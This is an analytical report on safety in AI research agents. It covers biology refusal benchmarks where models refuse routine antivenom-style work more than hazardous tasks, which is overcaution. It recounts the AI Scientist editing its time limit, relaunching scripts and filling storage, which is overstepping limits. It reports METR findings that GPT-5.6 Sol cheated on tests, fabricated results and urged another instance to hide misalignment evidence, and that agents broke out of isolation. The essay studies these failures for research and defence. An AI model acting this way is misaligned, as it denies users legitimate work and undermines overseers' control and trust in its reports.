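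The benchmark has 46 "Red-Team" tasks with a hidden hazard and 61 "Routine" tasks based on published research. In one Red-Team task, the user asks for help producing a protein that can be identified as a toxin only from the attached sequence file. In one Routine task, the user wants to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom.

Across the 16 combinations, refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62% on the Red-Team tasks and from 7% to 74% on the Routine ones. Anthropic's Opus models were the strictest on both. Nearly every combination refused the Routine tasks more often than the Red-Team tasks, which is the opposite of what a screen should do. The two rates correlated at 0.91, so the stricter systems mostly refused more tasks of both kinds.

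Wintermute and colleagues think the main cause is the wording of the requests. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, which can block a request before the agent examines the data. For example, GPT-5.5's provider filter blocked 40% of the Routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. A word such as "toxin" in an antivenom project can set off a filter, but the filter may miss a dangerous sequence in an attached file.

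The team also told the agents to judge whether each task was safe instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the Red-Team tasks, up slightly from 13%, but GPT-5.5's own refusals of Routine tasks also rose, to 20%. The team considers its evidence on reasoning preliminary because the provider filters blocked so many of the runs.

Not all refusals of Routine tasks are false alarms. The team stresses that these tasks are not "perfectly safe", and a cautious provider could reasonably decline some. The Red-Team results are harder to excuse because the team designed those tasks to have clear risks and little research value.

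*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single prompts instead of agents, which made it easier to isolate the effect of a request's subject. The team wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set share the same task but differ in whether the target protein is benign, borderline or dual-use (research on it could help or harm). Across 19 models, the share of prompts refused outright ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Three models failed to refuse a separate group of prompts that the team thought every model should refuse.

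The strictest models weren't the best at telling the risk levels apart. The team measured this with Youden's J, another name for the informedness score used for novelty checks. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without catching more dual-use prompts, which suggests it had started refusing more benign ones. Half of the 18 frontier models sometimes gave caveats on dual-use prompts but helped anyway, which a count of refusals wouldn't show.

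Refusals can also disrupt ordinary data analysis. In *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery tasks, Anthropic's Fable answered 108 of 181 tasks at the first two levels but only 2 of 22 at the third. It declined routine analyses of public datasets, including four that all eight comparison models solved perfectly. The results don't show why it refused. The team has applied for access through Anthropic's programme for verified life-science organisations, which would let them test whether the refusals depend on the safeguard settings.

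These results come from tests of particular versions and access routes. Company researchers created the two biology benchmarks, and their employers may benefit from fewer refusals. Neither benchmark covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

A related group of benchmarks tests for research misconduct. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026) pairs 18 kinds of misconduct with 18 ethical tasks, so that a model can't do well by refusing everything. The misconduct includes fabrication, unauthorised data use and ignoring possible dual use. In one task from *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a supervisor orders the agent to change a result to fit the hypothesis. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) gives agents research dilemmas in which the honest response is to stop and explain why. These tests are worthwhile, but an agent that refuses to fake data might still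 help with a dangerous experiment.

### Why most flagged ideas may be harmless

Even an accurate screen can produce mostly false alarms if hazardous ideas are rare. Suppose a pipeline proposes 2,000 ideas, of which 20 are hazardous. A screen that catches 95% of the hazardous ideas and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones would flag 19 hazardous ideas and 99 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
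|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless | 99 | 1,881 | 1,980 |
| Total | 118 | 1,882 | 2,000 |

Only 19 of the 118 flagged ideas, or 16%, are hazardous. In general, if h is the share of ideas that are hazardous, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are correct = c × h / (c × h + f × (1 − h))

If one idea in 1,000 is hazardous instead of one in 100, the share of flags that are correct falls to about 2%, because the same screen has to judge about ten times as many harmless ideas for each hazardous one. The made-up screen's informedness is 0.90, which is higher than any in RefusalBench.

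Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged ideas. If a person reviews each one for ten minutes, the 118 flags take about 20 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 2,000 ideas, so the screen saves a lot of work even though most of its flags are wrong. If the software silently deletes flagged ideas, it discards 99 harmless ones to stop 19 hazardous ones. That may still be worthwhile if the hazard is a pandemic, but probably not if it is broken equipment.

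False alarms also add up over a long project, because a refusal at any step can stop the whole task. If a harmless project has to pass ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one stops it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Developers could stop fewer harmless projects by sending doubtful cases to a person, but someone then has to be available while the pipeline runs.

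### Limits that better filters won't remove

Some errors come from a lack of context. BioSecBench-Refusal classes the cobra-toxin task as routine research, while RefusalBench puts a similar request, to design a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, in its dual-use tier. Both labels are defensible, since such a protein may neutralise the toxin, but work with dangerous toxins deserves extra care. The right decision depends on who is asking, what facilities they have and what they plan to do next, and a user can lie about all of these.

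Wintermute and colleagues therefore argue that a consumer assistant and a platform for verified scientists should have different standards. Verification would help with the antivenom researcher, but less with an idea that becomes dangerous without anyone intending it, since a verified scientist's pipeline can also propose a hazardous substance.

Ideas that are harmless separately can also cause harm when combined. One project might find a faster way to detect flaws in old software, and another might find a more reliable way to install programs on thousands of computers. Both are useful to people who maintain computer systems, but together they could help someone spread malware. If a screen checks each idea separately, approving both would be reasonable.

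Checking combinations of ideas soon becomes impractical. A list of 100 ideas contains 161,700 possible groups of three, almost all of which would be harmless. Co-Scientist can review a new hypothesis after its evolution agent has combined two old ones. But if a person combines results from separate runs, perhaps on systems from different companies, no single screen has access to all of them.

Like an LLM judge of research quality, a risk screen may share the generator's blind spots. If a model fails to identify a compound as poisonous, it may propose the compound without a warning and then approve it when acting as the safety reviewer. Two independent screens that each miss 10% of hazards would together miss 1%, but two with identical blind spots would still miss 10%.

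SafeScientist's prompt monitor combines Llama Guard and SafeChecker. On the plain requests, adding the second component helped much less than its individual catch rate would suggest, because the two often missed the same requests. Llama Guard missed 20.8% and SafeChecker 15.8%. If their misses had been independent, the combined filter would have missed about 3.3%, but it missed 13.3%. Some of the missed requests may have been legitimate ones that both components were right to pass, so the overlap may not all be error.

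Checks outside the pipeline are less likely to share a model's mistakes. Wintermute and colleagues mention institutional biosafety oversight and DNA order screening. If a project needs to order DNA, a company that compares the order with known dangerous sequences can catch a toxin that both the generator and the safety reviewer missed.

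## What an agent's attempt to extend its own time limit shows

In 2024, some of the AI Scientist's experiments ran past their time limit, and the system edited the code to allow more time instead of making the experiments faster. Even a perfect screen for dangerous ideas would not have prevented this, the system's best-known misbehaviour, because the research ideas were harmless.

### What happened in 2024

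The fullest account from the time is a passage on safe code execution in the system's first paper, *The AI Scientist* (2024). It describes three problems:

- When experiments exceeded the time limit, the system in some cases tried to extend the limit.
- In one run, the system added a command to the experiment script that started the same script again. The copies multiplied until a person stepped in to stop them.
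- In another run, the system changed the script to save a checkpoint (a copy of the network in its current state) after every training step. The copies took up nearly a terabyte of storage.

Sakana AI presented the time-limit and relaunch incidents as "bloopers" in its launch announcement, with images of the edited code. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, adds that one edit raised the limit from two hours to four. Cong Lu and Jeff Clune worked on both the AI Scientist and the collection, so its account is the developers' own recollection rather than an independent investigation.

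The developers recommended strict sandboxing, including running the system in a container (an isolated environment with its own files), blocking internet access except to Semantic Scholar, and limiting storage.

### What the developers did not report

We don't know how often the system tried to extend its time limit. The 2024 paper says it happened "in some cases", the launch announcement describes a single case, and the 2026 account says "occasionally". The wording could fit three attempts, about 0.5% of the 616 ideas in the published experiments, or thirty, about 5%.

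The developers also don't say which model tried to extend its time limit. They used four models from four companies, and the attempt would mean something different depending on whether one model or all four tended to do this.

It's also unclear whether the longer limit ever took effect. In the code Sakana AI released, a separate program called the runner starts the experiment script and stops it after two hours. The agent edits the script, not the runner. The published image appears to show a time check inside the script, possibly from an earlier version of the software. If the limit was in the script, the announcement's statement that the system modified "its own code" is misleading, because the agent was supposed to edit that file.

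The accounts of the sandbox conflict too. Dharna and colleagues write that the code ran in a "controlled sandbox", while *The AI Scientist* refers to "minimal direct sandboxing". I would trust *The AI Scientist*'s earlier description more, since it was meant to warn users about the released software.

Press coverage made the incidents sound more dramatic than they were. The Stack reported that the model "rebooted systems", but the paper describes only a script that restarted itself. The blog post *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* refers to an AI that tried to "launch new instances of itself", which could easily suggest a language model making copies of itself. The experiment script, an ordinary program for training a small network, was what multiplied.

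### How an error message can lead to a longer limit

The template-based version uses an open-source coding assistant called Aider to edit the experiment script. The steps that led to the time-limit edit were probably these:

1. Aider receives the idea, the baseline results and the maximum number of runs, and changes the script to carry out the experiment.
2. The runner starts the script and stops it if it takes too long.
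3. The software treats this as a failed run and sends Aider a message that the run timed out after a certain number of seconds.
4. Aider has to produce a change that lets the next run succeed.

A timeout message points to a time limit, whereas most error messages point to something a programmer should fix, such as a misspelled name. If the script contains that limit, raising it is the most direct response. Speeding up the code is harder, because the agent first has to find the slow part and may have to shrink the experiment.

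The published prompt for this step tells the agent how many runs it has, but doesn't mention a time limit or a reason for one. A graduate student would know that computing time costs money and that other people may be waiting for the machine. The agent's instructions included neither fact, so to the agent the limit was just another cause of a failed run.

The prompt may also have caused the relaunch. In it, the developers wrote that "we will run the command" after each change, and added in capitals, "YOUR PROPOSED CHANGE MUST USE THIS COMMAND FORMAT". They meant that the edited script had to work with their command, but a model could plausibly have read this as an instruction to put the command in the script, which would make the script start itself.

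The same tendency to remove obstacles was sometimes useful. The developers had forgotten to create a results folder in the grokking template, and the agent caught and fixed the resulting error in every run that produced a paper. Nobody had authorised that change either. The agent encountered both the missing folder and the time limit as errors that stopped its experiment, though they are very different to the person paying for the computer.

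### Debugging, reward hacking or resistance

The most innocent reading is that the agent's attempt to extend its time limit was ordinary debugging. Its job was to repair failed runs, and it made a repair its developers didn't want. A new employee who hasn't been told what a spending cap is for makes a similar mistake by raising it when an order won't go through.

Another reading is that the agent was reward hacking, which means meeting the measured objective in a way the designers did not intend. The objective here would be to finish the run, which the agent could do by extending the time limit instead of writing the efficient code the developers had in mind. The term is imperfect because the AI Scientist doesn't train its language model during a run, so there is no reward in the technical sense. But the model's earlier training on coding tasks may have favoured any change that made an error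 go away.

The same paper has a clearer example of gaming a measure. With the template that trains a small language model, a few ideas gave the model information about later characters, which improved its score without making it better at prediction. The developers write that these ideas "effectively cheat". Extending the time limit doesn't falsify a result in this way, because a four-hour experiment can still produce a correct measurement, though comparing it with a two-hour baseline may be unfair.

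The most worrying reading is that the agent was resisting control and opposed the limit because it was a restriction. Dharna and colleagues quote the developers' statement that the agent "tried sneaky ways to run code for longer". They also ask what "a more Machiavellian and devious agent" might try in the future. "Sneaky" implies that the agent intended to deceive, but the developers describe no attempt to hide the edits. They add that such attempts are easy to spot and patch at current capabilities.

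Experiments could help to separate these readings:

| Test | Ordinary debugging | Reward hacking | Resistance to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent that the limit is fixed, and why | It speeds up or shrinks the experiment | It may still change the limit if that helps it finish | It still tries to change the limit |
| Add a restriction that doesn't affect the task | It ignores the restriction | It ignores the restriction | It tries to remove the restriction |
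| Make a faster method as easy as a longer limit | It may choose either | It chooses whichever gets the better score | It prefers to remove the limit |
| Ask for a report of all changes | It lists the edit | It may leave the edit out | It hides the edit |

Researchers would need to repeat each test many times with each model, since the result could differ from one run to the next. They would also need the complete logs, including the text the model produced before each edit.

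Concealment suggests a plan but doesn't prove there was one. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2001 experiment in which Claus Wilke and colleagues tried to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. The researchers tested each mutant separately and discarded the fast ones. The programs evolved to stop copying themselves in the test environment, so they passed. This looked like playing dead, but the programs were far too simple to have a plan. Selection had kept the ones that happened to behave differently during the test.

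Ordinary debugging best explains the evidence from 2024. The agent was supposed to repair failed runs, and the published prompt contains no rule against changing the limit. The other incidents also look like bad programming. Saving a checkpoint after every step wasted storage without helping the experiment, and the nonstop relaunching led to a crash. A mild form of reward hacking remains possible, because a model that had learned to make errors disappear would have made the same edit. I see no good evidence of resistance to control, though three briefly described incidents can't rule it out.

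A harmless explanation doesn't make the behaviour safe, however, because a careless edit can fill a disk as quickly as a malicious one. *The AI Scientist* claims only that bypassing an experimenter's constraints has "potential implications for AI safety", which seems right whichever explanation is correct.

### Why a check on ideas would have missed it

Nothing in a proposal to compare learning rates suggests that the experiment will fill a terabyte of storage, so a risk screen would have been right to pass it. Even a detailed plan might only mention saving checkpoints, which is normal practice. The script saved them too often, and that appeared only in the code.

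The way the system chooses ideas may still have made timeouts more likely. The idea prompt leaves out the two-hour limit, so the model can rate a plan as feasible without considering whether it can finish in time, as it did with the plan for 600 training runs. Each timeout gives the agent another chance to change the limit. Adding a sentence about running time to the prompt would probably have prevented some timeouts.

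### Stating a limit and enforcing it

A developer can state a limit in the prompt, for example by writing that each run must finish within two hours because other people need the machine. This takes almost no effort, and it lets the agent plan an experiment that fits the limit. Prompt instructions can also be effective. An early version of the AI Scientist's writing prompt required ablation studies, which test a method with one component removed. When the system hadn't run any, it sometimes made up a whole table of results. The developers fixed this by telling it to include only results it had directly observed.

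A stated time limit works only if the model follows it. With an enforced limit, a separate program that the agent cannot edit measures the running time and stops the experiment after two hours. If the agent changes the limit in its own script from two hours to four, the experiment still stops after two.

Another anecdote from Dharna and colleagues shows the difference in a physical machine. Researchers trained a neural network to control the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor by adjusting magnetic coils. The network kept the plasma stable, but it used coils intended for another purpose and put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. Human engineers knew not to use the coils this way, but nobody had included that rule in the training objective. The physicists asked the researchers, who then removed those coils from the network's available actions and retrained it, not to use the strategy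 again. After that, preventing the strain no longer depended on what the network had learned.

An enforced limit restricts only the resource it measures. A two-hour time limit, for example, wouldn't necessarily have prevented the storage problem, because writing a terabyte in two hours takes about 139 megabytes per second, well within the speed of a modern disk. AI Engineer's guide to sandboxes lists separate limits for processor use, memory, the number of processes, storage, output and elapsed time. It also calls for exhaustion tests, in which developers use up each resource to check that the limit holds. A cap on the number of processes would have contained the relaunching script much sooner than a person could.

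The main disadvantage of enforced limits is that they are inflexible. A program that stops every experiment after two hours will stop some that needed only ten more minutes. The best arrangement is probably to enforce the limit, explain it in the prompt, and let the agent ask a person for more time. The agent then has a legitimate way to deal with the limit, and the person has a chance to notice when an experiment is much larger than it should be.

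### Stronger models in 2026

The 2024 incidents involved older models, but the problem persists in better ones. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

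The AI Scientist's time-limit edit would be a borderline case under this definition, because it went against the developers' expectations but the published instructions didn't forbid it. Some of the cheating METR found is harder to excuse as ordinary debugging, because a model that looks up the expected answer hasn't fixed anything.

METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. According to the news site Transformer's article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

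| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the existing state of the art.

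An AI scientist pipeline that picks the best-scoring experiment has a worse version of this problem, because it selects for successful cheating. Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of attempts, and cheating always gets the top score. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one cheat is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The pipeline would therefore choose a cheating attempt more often than an honest one, even though 99% of attempts are honest. This is a good reason to audit results before ranking them, as Choi and colleagues' idea manager does.

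Cheating also directly threatens automated research when the product is a paper rather than a score. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for GPT-5.6 "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

METR also reports signs of concealment, which the 2024 accounts don't describe. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to instruct another instance to hide evidence of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers want. This makes an innocent explanation less plausible, at least for those incidents. It doesn't establish a general drive to resist control, and METR mainly tested what the model could do rather than its motives.

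The rate of detected cheating depends partly on the conditions of the test. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

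Isolation can also fail. OpenAI and METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face the previous month, during a cybersecurity evaluation in which they were supposed to be isolated. Developers therefore need to monitor what agents do as well as limit what they can access.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open, since OpenAI had caught it through monitoring and reported it. METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. The AI Scientist's developers could spot the longer time limit because the agent had left it visible in the code.
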